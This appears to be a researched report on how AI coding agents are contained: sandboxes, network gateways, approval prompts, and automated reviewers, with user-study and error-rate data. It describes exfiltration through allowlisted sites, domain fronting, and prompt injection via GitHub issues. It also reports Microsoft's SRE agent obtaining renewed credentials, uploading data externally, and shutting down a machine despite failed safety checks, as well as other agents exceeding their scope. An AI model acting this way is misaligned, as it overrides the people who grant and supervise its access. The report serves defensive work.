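Blocking all network access is simple, but many tasks need some access, for example to download a software library. The usual compromise is to route all of the agent's traffic through a gateway outside the sandbox. When a program tries to connect to a site, the gateway checks the site's name against an allowlist and forwards or refuses the request.

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains why limits on files and on the network depend on each other. A hijacked agent with unrestricted network access can send out any secret it can read, and one with unrestricted file access can change system files to gain network access.

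Codex has an optional network gateway for work on a user's own machine. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, the gateway blocks every outside destination until someone allows it, and deny rules override allow rules. By default, it also blocks connections to private addresses, even when an allowed domain name points to one. OpenAI warns that this check reduces but does not eliminate the risk of DNS rebinding, in which an attacker who controls a domain name switches it from a public address to the address of a machine inside the victim's network.

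A gateway protects only the traffic that goes through it. The firewall for GitHub's Copilot cloud agent covers programs that the agent starts from its command line, but not MCP servers or the steps that prepare the machine. GitHub also warns that the firewall is not comprehensive protection and that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

### Codex's modes

Codex has one setting for what commands can do and another for when to ask the user. The first has three common modes:

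- In read-only mode, Codex can inspect files but needs approval to edit them, run commands or use the network.
- In workspace-write mode, the usual choice for local work, it can edit files and run commands in the project folder and temporary folders. The network is off by default.
- In danger-full-access mode, it runs without any sandbox limits on files or the network.

The approval setting also has three common values. With "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. With "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. With "never", it doesn't ask. Because the settings are separate, a user can turn off approval prompts and keep the sandbox. Commands that need more access then fail. Combining "never" with full access removes both protections, and OpenAI recommends against it.

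Codex keeps some folders read-only even inside a writable project, including `.git`, which holds the version history, and `.codex`, which holds Codex's settings. Changes to files like these can take effect outside the sandbox. Anthropic warns that an agent able to write to Claude Code's configuration could add programs that run unsandboxed the next time someone starts Claude Code. Zed, another code editor, has similar defaults, blocking network requests and any writing to `.git` or outside the project.

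The cloud version of Codex runs each task in two phases. The setup phase can use the network and any secrets the deployer has configured, for example to install software. Codex then removes the secrets and starts the agent, by default without internet access.

### The report repair inside the sandbox

Suppose the retailer's employee starts Codex in the report project, using workspace-write mode with approvals on request. Codex can read the script and correct the column name without asking. When Codex tests the script, the script tries to connect to the customer database on another machine. The sandbox blocks the connection, and Codex has to ask the employee for approval.

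The retailer could avoid these requests by turning on network access and the gateway and adding the database to the allowlist. The database is on the company's private network, and Codex blocks hostnames that resolve to private addresses, so the rule would have to give the database's exact IP address. If that address changed, the rule would stop working until somebody updated it.

The agent can still do damage inside the boundary. It can delete or overwrite any unprotected file in the project, including changes the employee hasn't committed to the version history. Committed versions are safe because `.git` is read-only. A bad edit to the script could do more harm than a deletion. If a hijacked agent adds a line that copies customer records, the sandbox may block that line during the test, but the nightly job runs the same script outside the sandbox with its own access to the database. The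 retailer then depends on somebody noticing the line before the job runs.

Once a sandbox lets an agent connect to a database, it doesn't protect the data there. It allows both a query for sales figures and a command to delete them, so the agent's database permissions have to prevent the deletion.

Reading is much less restricted than writing. Wiesen says that Codex can read files almost anywhere on the machine by default. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes a newer system, still in beta, that can deny access to particular files, such as the configuration files where programmers often keep passwords. A sandbox doesn't change what the harness sends to the model's provider.

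### Leaks through allowed destinations

OpenAI's *Agent internet access* gives an example in which a user asks Codex to fix a problem reported on GitHub. The report contains an instruction to run a command that sends the project's latest commit message to an outside server. An allowlist that omits this server would block the leak.

A network allowlist would not help if the attacker chose a destination on the list. The cloud version of Codex offers a preset allowlist of sites that programmers commonly need, including github.com, google.com and azure.com. Anyone can open an account on these services and store files there. If an attacker planted an instruction for the agent to upload sales data to the attacker's GitHub account, the network gateway would detect only a connection to an approved site.

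Anthropic's *Sandboxing* warns about this problem with github.com and describes another. Claude Code's built-in gateway relies on the site name the program gives it and does not decrypt the traffic, so a program may be able to name an approved site while connecting to a different one, a technique known as domain fronting.

Deployers can narrow these routes. Codex can restrict web requests to methods meant for reading, which blocks ordinary uploads, although a program can still send a small amount of data in the address it requests. A gateway that decrypts traffic can inspect what is leaving, but the deployer has to run it and install its certificate in the sandbox. GitHub's firewall accepts rules for a whole site or for a particular path on it. In Claude Code's web version, a gateway checks that the agent is sending code changes to the right branch before adding the real GitHub credential,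 which never enters the sandbox.

### Why people turn sandboxes off

In September 2025, Codex had no sandbox for Windows users. They could either approve nearly every command, even ones that only read files, or give Codex full access. Users face much the same choice when a sandbox blocks too much.

Some common tools do not work inside a sandbox. Docker, which programmers use to run containers, is incompatible with Claude Code's command sandbox, and Anthropic suggests running it outside. If the sandbox blocks another command, Claude may ask the user for permission to run it again without the sandbox. Administrators can disable this option. If the sandbox cannot start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. This default is riskier, and administrators can change it too.

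Network allowlists need regular maintenance. OpenAI says that finding the right sites may take "some trial and error". Maintenance is harder for companies whose firewalls recognise only numeric addresses. Microsoft's *Azure SRE Agent network integration (preview)* explains that GitHub and the main software libraries use large ranges of addresses that change often, and that an outdated list breaks the agent. Microsoft offers switches that send traffic for these services around the company's network, but recommends them only as a temporary measure.

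People may turn off the whole sandbox to fix a single failure. In *Cursor Puts itself in more restrictive Sandbox mode*, a post on Cursor's forum, a user reports that GitHub's command-line tool worked once, then failed until they told the agent to turn the sandbox off. One complaint doesn't show how common this is. By default, GitHub also lets repository administrators disable its firewall, though their organisation can prevent this.

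### Interruptions, overhead and finished work

Developers have mostly measured how much sandboxes reduce interruptions. In October 2025, Anthropic reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. In February 2026, Cursor reported that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than unsandboxed ones, and that a third of requests on supported systems ran in the sandbox. Neither company published the number of sessions or showed that the agents it compared were doing similar work. Anthropic counted prompts while Cursor counted stops, so their figures also measure different things.

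Neither figure measures safety. A sandbox with loose rules would prevent more interruptions than a strict one, because fewer commands would need permission to run outside it.

There is less evidence on whether sandboxed agents finish their work. Haugland and colleagues compared agents with and without the sandbox on Cursor's internal benchmark and found that agents often repeated a blocked command without asking for more access. The researchers then changed the error messages to name the restriction and sometimes suggest requesting permission. They report that results improved significantly but give no completion rates. In Jing's tests, the sandbox caused all the wrongful denials of ordinary tasks.

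Anthropic describes the performance overhead of its command sandbox as minimal, with some file operations slightly slower, but gives no figure.

### Microsoft's redesign of the Azure SRE Agent

Microsoft's Azure SRE (site reliability engineering) Agent investigates and repairs faults in cloud systems. *If you want a secure AI agent, start restricting its environment* (2026), by Microsoft engineers Sanchit Mehta and Vishesh Agarwal, describes how the company rebuilt the agent after four incidents, none of which involved an attacker.

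In an early test, the agent's temporary GitHub credential expired. The agent read the harness's source code, reconstructed the login process and asked a researcher to complete it, then saved the new credentials for later use. In a second case, it needed to read a screenshot but had no tool for images, so it uploaded the screenshot to a free online text-recognition service. In a third, it found a customer's password in a code repository and saved it to memory with a note never to use it. In a fourth, the agent had to complete five safety checks before shutting down a virtual machine. The logging service failed after the third check, but the agent shut the machine down anyway because the situation resembled an earlier one where that had been safe.

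The original design ran the harness, the agent's code and its credentials on one machine. The agent's prompt included an instruction not to send data out, but the network did not block it from doing so. Microsoft moved the agent's commands and tools into a small virtual machine and left the harness outside, where the agent cannot read or change it. It chose virtual machines over containers because containers share the host's kernel. A gateway now blocks outgoing traffic by default, which would have stopped the screenshot upload.

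The gateway also acts as a credential proxy, keeping real credentials out of the virtual machine. A tool receives only a single-use placeholder that is valid for one call, destination and operation. Microsoft's engineers argue that an allowlist alone would not be enough, because an agent could send a stolen credential to a service it needs, such as GitHub.

Microsoft's documentation doesn't fully match this account. The article, published in August 2026, says the gateway blocks outgoing traffic by default, but a June copy of the network documentation lists unrestricted internet access as the default. Microsoft may have changed the default in between, or the article may describe a stricter setup than customers get automatically. One passage in Microsoft's security overview says the tool process receives a short-lived token, but another says the gateway attaches the token and the tool's code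 never handles it.

The article gives no incident rates from before and after the redesign. It also reports further gaps, including one that let the agent carry out a blocked action by using a different tool.

Isolation would not have prevented the other two incidents. The customer's password was ordinary text in a file the agent was supposed to read. Microsoft is testing a filter that removes such secrets before they reach the model. The agent that shut down the virtual machine used a permitted route and valid access, so it broke none of the sandbox's rules. Microsoft is building a separate check that would evaluate each action's target and the evidence for taking that action. For now, the agent can read on its own, but a person must approve every change, and it cannot delete anything.

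## Asking the user for approval

Permission rules and sandboxes block some actions and leave others for a person to decide. When the retailer's agent tries to reach the customer database from inside Codex's sandbox, the employee gets a prompt to approve or refuse the attempt. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's Manual mode prompts the user before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. In both cases, the protection depends on how well the person judges each request.

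### What the user has to judge

Suppose the agent asks to run the retailer's report script with an option called "reset", and the prompt shows the employee the command to allow or refuse. A good answer depends on the action's scope, whether anyone could undo it, and whether the employee asked for it. The command might affect one temporary table or the whole sales database. The nightly job might rebuild the cleared figures, or they might exist nowhere else. The reset might be necessary for the repair or something extra that the agent added.

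The employee can't answer these questions from the text of the command alone. They would have to read the script, know what backups exist and remember exactly what the task was. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) recommends that prompts show whether and how the user can roll an action back. It also recommends separating what an agent is allowed to do from what the user wanted. One programmer interviewed for the paper gave an agent access to a whole workspace so that it could change one project. The agent also changed other projects, which its permissions allowed but the programmer hadn't wanted.

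Refusals can be unclear too. Another programmer in the study refused several of Codex's requests while debugging. Codex eventually stopped asking but kept working, and the programmer could not tell whether its new approach respected the refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest letting users choose between refusing one action and ruling out a whole approach. A user who won't let an agent read a password file may also want to rule out any plan that needs the password.

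### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people answer these prompts. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, and knew that someone was evaluating them but not which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous ran.

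The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the reviewer alone blocked 800 commands and the testers alone refused 6. The rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| | Reviewer blocked | Reviewer allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
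| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The false-negative rate was therefore 86.4% for the testers and 11.0% for the model reviewer. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 dangerous commands, only six more than the reviewer stopped by itself. The testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the reviewer blocked but only 5.2% of those it missed, which suggests that the commands it missed were also harder for people to recognise. The 5.2% is a rough estimate because it is based on only six refusals.

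Testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the reviewer's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, the loss of care that comes from answering many similar prompts. But fatigue within the session cannot explain most of the misses, because testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even near the start. The size of the decline is uncertain because Anthropic doesn't report how many testers saw the command late, or whether the vendor chose its position at random. Testers who got through more than 50 prompts may also have been quicker to approve things from the beginning.

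The testers may have been less careful than programmers usually are, because the code was unfamiliar and they had nothing of their own to lose. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 82.2% of respondents said they were more likely to grant a permission in a controlled or isolated environment. A tester who approved a destructive command might have overlooked the danger, or noticed it and decided that nothing in the test environment mattered. But knowing about the evaluation could also have made testers more careful than usual. The experiment shows that people can miss obvious dangers very often, but 13.6% is not a good estimate of how often programmers catch them in their own projects.

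Anthropic also gives no count of false positives, the harmless commands that testers or the reviewer blocked. It commissioned the study and published it while announcing that the reviewer would replace prompts as Claude Code's default, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Anthropic also compared manual approval with the automated reviewer in real work. It took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, all from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated reviewer. These users were working on their own projects, which removes the main weakness of the experiment. However, Anthropic did not assign them to a mode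 at random, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would make manual approval look less safe than it is.

### Approval rates and bypasses in everyday use

Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. (An earlier Anthropic figure, which Salerno and colleagues cite, was 93%.) Anthropic thinks a rate this high suggests that many users click through by reflex, but careful users would also approve most prompts if most requests were harmless. If 20 of the retailer's 10,000 monthly calls are dangerous, an employee who judged every call correctly would still approve 99.8% of them. The approval rate is weak evidence of how carefully users review requests unless one also knows how many requests were dangerous, so the experiment is more informative.

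Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond when Claude presents a plan for a whole task. They reject 39% of these plans. A plan gives the user more to judge, because it describes the approach before the agent commits to it. But rejecting a plan also means something different, because the option is called "No, keep planning" and lets the user tell Claude what to change. Many of those rejections are probably ordinary revisions unrelated to safety.

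As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands without an approval prompt, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow any command that starts an interpreter such as Python, but it doesn't say clearly whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. Allowing every Python command is almost the same as allowing everything, since a Python program can delete files or send data as easily as a shell command can. Someone who writes this rule to avoid prompts during testing may not realise how much it permits.

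Other users skip the prompts altogether. Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some point used the mode that bypasses permissions or clicked "don't ask again" on a shell command, and that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. These numbers don't show how much risk the users took, because Anthropic doesn't separate safer environments from riskier ones. Bypassing prompts is fairly safe inside a disposable virtual machine with no credentials, but not on a laptop that can log in to a live database.

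Most Claude Code users now have to choose manual approval if they want it. Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on several subscription plans in August 2026, and by late November its documentation listed it as the default for interactive terminal sessions on nearly all accounts. In Manual mode, a prompt for a shell command can include the option "Yes, and switch to auto mode", so a user who is tired of prompts can approve the command and end most further prompts with one choice. The documentation warns that automated review does not guarantee safety, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. That advice makes sense only if people examine an occasional important request much more carefully than the testers examined theirs.

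### How programmers say they decide

Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 programmers and other software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. Many look at one part of the request, such as the file name (31.8%) or the command or title (25.2%).

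Most respondents said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges (76.6%) and at unexpected requests (63.6%). Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 81.3% were more willing when the access had clear bounds, while 67.3% were less likely to approve a request that didn't match the task. Most would never grant access to sensitive data (61.7%) or full administrator rights (56.1%), and 23.4% would never let an agent delete anything.

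These criteria are sensible and closely match the questions of scope, reversibility and intention, but applying them takes time and attention. One interviewee called reading and answering every request "exhausting". Another said that clicking something every ten seconds defeats the purpose of a tool meant to save time. A third interviewee, with a deadline three hours away, described generating code, testing that it worked and shipping it without reading it. Of the respondents, 33.6% said they had become less careful about permission requests over time.

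The study relies on self-reports, and people may overstate their care. In a separate question, 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions, which is hard to reconcile with how Anthropic's testers behaved, even allowing for differences between the groups. People may also overestimate how well they understand agents. In the survey, 73.0% said they fully understood what their agents do, but almost half of the interviewees, who had to explain their understanding aloud, described it as partial or absent. The sample came from professional contacts and social media, so it may over-represent people with strong views about agents.

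### Approving what nobody asked for

People without software training face the same decisions when an agent manages their email, travel and money. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested three ways of asking for their permission. The 113 participants supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for the assigned tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overeager, which Yan calls overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading the user's bank transactions to help with the trip budget.

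One group approved or refused every action. In a second group, a model let some actions run and referred the rest to the participant. In a third, participants first set their own rules by choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private information. Actions outside these four categories ran automatically.

| Who decides | People | Prompts per person | Overreach blocked | Time spent deciding |
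|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user, for every action | 34 | 18.0 | 59.6% | 142.1 s |
| A model, which can refer actions to the user | 44 | 10.0 | 53.9% | 120.0 s |
| The user's own rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 128.8 s |

Writing rules in advance gave the weakest protection. After statistical adjustment, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the group that approved every action (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1). It also blocked 14.5 points less than the group with the model, but that difference was not reliable after a correction for multiple comparisons. Yan recruited some participants later and put them all in the rules group, so assignment was not fully random. In the initial, randomly assigned sample alone, the rules group blocked 25.0 points less than the group that approved every action, but only 16 people in that sample wrote rules.

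The rules were weak because most of them left the decision to the participant. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, and when the assistant then asked about an overreach action, they approved it 66.8% of the time. Of the 148 overreach actions that ran in this group, participants had approved 133 at a prompt, and 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule. Some participants also approved actions they had earlier said they would never want. Yan had asked about examples of the same actions before the simulated day began. In 56 cases, a participant had answered "never" and later got a prompt about that action. The participant approved it in 24 of those cases.

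It isn't clear why people who wrote rules approved more. Those who chose "never" for a category got no prompts about it, so the people who did get prompts may already have been more permissive. But that cannot explain the overall result, which also counts the actions that "never" rules blocked. Perhaps people felt that writing rules had already protected them. That explanation can't be tested with Yan's data, although participants in all three groups reported feeling highly in control.

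In the group with the model, the model could allow an action or refer it to the participant, but could not block it. It referred all seven overreach actions, and participants approved them 46.1% of the time. A reviewer that identifies every overreach action therefore still offers limited protection if it can only refer them to the user.

But some of these approvals were reasonable. In the group that decided everything, 88.2% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight. Nobody had asked for the call, but it is useful and does no obvious harm. Excluding it lowers the group's approval rate for overreach from 40.3% to 32.4%. The other actions include some that are much harder to defend, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet, which 35.3% approved.

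Yan suggests offering narrower rules based on what the user has already approved. For example, if the user has approved several messages to one colleague, the assistant could propose a rule that allows messages to that colleague but still requires approval for messages to anyone else. For actions that are easy to undo, Yan suggests a short countdown, after which the action goes ahead unless the user has canceled it.

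### Predicting the user's answer

Another way to reduce approval prompts is to predict the user's answer. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave 205 people in the United States scenarios in which an assistant requested permission to share personal data with a tool, for instance to book a flight. Participants could allow or refuse the sharing of each piece of data, either permanently or just once. In five of the 20 permission scenarios, the request included data that the tool did not need.

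Participants often shared too much, and only 3.0% never granted unnecessary access. They shared unneeded data about 78% of the time when they mistakenly believed the tool needed it, and about 38% of the time even when they recognised that it didn't. They were more protective of sensitive details such as social security numbers, which they sometimes withheld even when the tool needed them.

The researchers then built a model that predicts each person's answers from that person's earlier decisions and those of similar people. It was right 85.1% of the time, but it wrongly granted 15.2% of the requests that users had refused. When the model answered only if it was very confident, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but the user would have to decide about three quarters of the requests. A new user would not have to answer many questions first, since accuracy rose from 66.9% with no history to 77.7% after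 decisions on one to four scenarios.

Those figures cover only the permanent answers, "always share" and "never share". Wu and colleagues left out the cases where participants wanted the assistant to ask again next time, which are probably harder to predict. The 85.1% also measures agreement with users' decisions, not whether those decisions were wise. A model that learns from people who share too much will share too much on their behalf, and a system that learned from clicks on permission prompts would have the same problem. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval can reflect fatigue or a deadline, and that developers shouldn't treat it as a stable preference.

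### When trust in an agent changes

A user's trust in an agent is well calibrated if it matches how reliable the agent is at a given task. In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) examined whether trust varies with reliability from task to task. They asked 20 computer science students to complete five everyday tasks with OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent that runs on the user's own machine. The students had all used chatbots but had little experience with agents. After each task, they rated the agent on scales from 1 to 5.

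| Task | Success | Trust | Wants the agent to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

All 20 students raised the concern that OpenClaw had sent the email without showing them a draft. One had explicitly told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review first. Pochampally and colleagues call this reaction "delegation regret", meaning regret that the agent acted without authority, even when it did the work well. A milder form appeared in the scheduling task, where eight students were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them.

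The researchers attribute the loss of trust to the email being irreversible and reaching another person. They note that the assignment check had higher stakes but did not cause the same reaction. In that task, though, the agent only recommended a file, and the student could verify the choice before submitting anything, so the students may have objected to the agent taking the final step itself. The email also had the lowest rating for success, so some of the drop in trust could reflect worse work. All the students did the tasks in the same order, and the email came second, when they were still getting used to the agent. The study supports the claim that a person's trust in the same agent varies from task to task, but it can't show which feature of the email lowered trust.

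Fifteen of the 20 students wanted better previews before the agent acts. A preview would have prevented the surprise, but an older study suggests that it would not reliably prevent harm. In *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, Zhang, Guo and Li (2024) asked 300 people to write a message, such as a reply to a friend or a social media post, and then compare it with one from an agent. The agent's messages all revealed something sensitive, such as another job candidate's traumatic experience, but 48.0% of participants preferred the agent's version or thought both were good. If they had sent the versions they preferred, the rate of harmful disclosure would have risen from 15.7% to between 38.4% and 55.0%, depending on how one counts those who liked both. The agents ran on models from the GPT-4 era or earlier, so the study is weak evidence of how often current agents leak secrets. The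 finding about people is probably less dated. Participants saw the whole message, but many judged it on its tone and wording and missed the disclosure.

### Warranted reliance and habituation

As Claude Code users gain experience, they more often let the agent act without approving each action, but they also interrupt it more, according to data Anthropic published in February 2026. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* reports that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), Anthropic's article as reposted by The Greek Courier, reports that users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in around 9%.

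Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, with new users checking each action in advance and experienced users letting the agent work and stepping in when something needs correcting. That is plausible and fits the survey by Salerno and colleagues, in which 69.2% said they interrupt, redirect or stop an agent when necessary. But supervision could also have declined despite these figures, because a turn is all the work an agent does between two messages from the user, and turns can vary greatly in length. If a new user's turns contain 10 actions on average, an interruption rate of 5% means one interruption for every 200 actions. If an experienced user's turns contain 30 actions, a rate of 9% means one for every 333. The actual averages may be quite different, but the example shows that more interruptions per turn need not mean closer supervision. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving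 in software development but barely exist anywhere else* interprets the same data more cautiously, stating in a heading that experienced users don't intervene much more often.

A user may have good reasons to stop checking an agent closely. The agent may have done the same kind of task well many times, a sandbox may limit the damage, or a backup may make mistakes easy to repair. This reliance is warranted because the user checks less when the risk is lower. Habituation, by contrast, is a loss of attention caused by repetition alone, whatever the agent is asking to do. One programmer interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said the requests kept looking similar, "so after that, I stopped caring".

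Warranted reliance and habituation are hard to tell apart from ordinary usage data, since in both cases the user approves quickly or stops asking for prompts. The difference should be visible when a request is unusual. A user whose reliance is warranted would slow down for a request to delete a database, while a habituated user would approve it like the others. People's reliance looks mostly warranted from what they say. The students wanted to approve an email but not a file search, and the programmers said they look harder at deletions. The best evidence about what people do comes from Anthropic's testers, most of whom approved the dangerous command. It is unknown whether they would have approved it with their own files at risk.

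A good track record is weak evidence of how an agent would respond to an attack. An agent that has read 500 web pages without trouble may never have encountered a prompt injection. The record is better evidence about routine work, where the same kinds of mistake recur and the user has had a chance to see them.

A deployer could repeat Anthropic's test during normal work to find out which kind of reliance its staff have. The retailer could occasionally replace a prompt with a simulated dangerous request, much as many companies test staff with fake phishing emails, and compare how often employees refuse it early and late in a session. If employees approve most of these requests, the retailer should not rely on prompts to protect the customer database and should remove the agent's permission to delete from it.

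## Letting a second model approve or block actions

An automated reviewer answers approval prompts in the user's place after reading the proposed action and part of the session's history. Anthropic released one for Claude Code in March 2026, in a setting called auto mode, and OpenAI released Auto-review for Codex in April. Anthropic's reviewer blocked far more dangerous commands than the company's paid testers did. However, both companies' reviewers miss some dangerous actions, and many actions never reach them.

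### How auto mode decides

When Claude Code's agent proposes a tool call in auto mode, the harness goes through three tiers, which Anthropic describes in its engineering post:

1. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as those that read and search files, along with anything the user's own rules allow.
2. The harness allows edits to files inside the project folder, because the user can review those through version control.
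3. The reviewer judges everything else, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes elsewhere on the machine.

Auto mode suspends any user rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code, such as one that allows every Python command. Otherwise the commands that could do the most damage would run without being checked by the reviewer.

The review has two stages. In the first, the model answers only "block" or "allow", without reasoning, under instructions to lean towards blocking. An allowed action runs immediately. If the answer is "block", the model gets the same material again with an instruction to reason carefully, and this second answer is final. Most actions pass the first stage, so the slower second stage runs only occasionally.

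At launch, the reviewer's instructions listed more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside, turning off logging and skipping safety checks on shared systems. Deployers can add rules and exceptions and name the domains and storage they trust. The reviewer must also treat anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise, and treat "can we fix this?" as a question, not an order.

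Suppose the retailer's agent is repairing the sales report in auto mode. It reads the script and corrects the column name without review. Then it tries to run the script with the "reset" option, which clears last month's figures. This is a shell command, so it goes to the reviewer, which should block it because the employee asked only for a repair. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. It might then run the script without the option. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the employee for approval.

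An agent can also hand part of its task to another agent, called a subagent. The subagent receives the first agent's instructions as if they came from the user, so they all look authorised. The reviewer therefore checks the instructions before the handover, while it can still compare them with what the user said. It also checks each of the subagent's actions, then goes over the full list when the subagent finishes, in case something the subagent read has hijacked it. If the reviewer finds a problem at this last check, it only adds a warning to the subagent's report.

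### What the reviewer reads

Auto mode's reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes the agent's own prose and the results of its tool calls.

The reviewer does not see the agent's prose, so the agent cannot use it to argue for an action. The retailer's agent might write that the reset is safe because the employee implicitly approved it, and a reviewer that read this might accept it. Leaving out tool results keeps the reviewer from reading instructions that attackers have planted in them. If the agent follows an instruction on a web page to send its configuration files to an outside address, the reviewer sees only the command that sends them, and can block it because nothing in the employee's request calls for it. A separate scanner checks tool results for planted instructions and adds a warning before the agent reads them.

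The reviewer also loses useful facts this way. In Anthropic's example of a user who says "cancel my job", the reviewer cannot check whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. It also would not see a reply from the retailer's database showing that the agent had connected to the live copy.

When Anthropic also gave the reviewer the agent's prose and the tool results, the reviewer became worse at judging overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

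Later versions restored some of the reviewer's context. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the reviewer now also reads the project's standing instructions. When a command could discard uncommitted work, Claude Code first checks whether any exists and passes the result to the reviewer.

Users can change the reviewer's decisions through what they say in the conversation. If the employee writes "don't push", the reviewer blocks attempts to push code to the shared repository, even though its default rules would allow many of them. It rereads the conversation for this instruction each time, so the restriction can disappear if Claude Code shortens a long session, whereas a permission rule would stay in place. To approve a blocked action, the employee has to name the specific danger, such as which branch the agent will overwrite.

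### Auto-review at the sandbox boundary

OpenAI's *Auto-review*, part of the Codex documentation, describes a reviewer with a narrower job. The sandbox stays in place, and anything it already allows runs without review. The reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise wait for a person, such as commands that need to run outside the sandbox, blocked network connections, edits outside the permitted folders and visits to new websites.

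Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use:

| What happens | Actions |
|---|---|
| The action runs inside the sandbox without review | 9,280 |
| The reviewer approves the action | 713 |
| The reviewer denies it and Codex finds a safer way to continue | 4 |
| The reviewer denies it and Codex stops to ask the user | 3 |

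Auto-review interrupted someone for three of the 720 requests to leave the sandbox, 240 times fewer than manual approval, which would have interrupted someone for every request. OpenAI reports roughly 200 times fewer interruptions in its internal sessions. The ratio depends heavily on the sandbox settings, because a tighter sandbox sends more requests to the reviewer.

In the report repair, Codex's request to reach the customer database would go to the reviewer instead of the employee.

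OpenAI's reviewer receives more information than Anthropic's. It gets the agent's visible messages and relevant tool results, but not its hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. It could therefore detect that the database is the live one. The same inputs also expose it to the agent's arguments and to any instructions an attacker has planted in a tool result. Trębacz and colleagues report that people and automated systems testing Auto-review found ways to mislead it into approving commands, but they don't say whether those methods used the extra information.

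Codex stops the agent's turn after three denials in a row or ten within the last 50 reviews. The user can approve one denied action for a single retry. The reviewer checks the retry too and can deny it again if the policy doesn't let users override that kind of denial.

The two designs leave different gaps. If Codex deletes an uncommitted file in the project folder, Auto-review doesn't check the deletion, because the sandbox permits it. Claude Code's reviewer checks a shell command that deletes the same file, but not an edit that empties it.

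### The published error rates

Anthropic published its first measurements on 25 March 2026. It tested the reviewer on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to steal data. An employee had refused each overeager action, or somebody had flagged it afterwards.

| | False positives, real calls | False negatives, overeager actions | False negatives, synthetic data theft |
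|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most of the false positives, but it also lets through some dangerous actions that the first stage had caught. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents about nine misses among only 52 overeager actions, and a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed, and those may be the hardest for a reviewer to recognise.

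In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to it. For example, a user might say "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), and the reviewer would treat this as permission to overwrite the shared version history. Anthropic tried rewording the reviewer's instructions but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

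OpenAI reports recall, the share of dangerous actions that the reviewer catches. Recall was 90.3% on synthetic overeager actions and 99.3% on synthetic prompt injections that tried to run outside code, steal secrets or upload data. Adding attacks that delete or tamper with data lowered the second figure to 90.2%. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly allowed these because they weren't serious enough to block, and that researchers often agreed. On the hard version of the MonitoringBench benchmark, recall was 96.1%, but this counts a sequence of actions as caught if the reviewer would have rejected any one of them.

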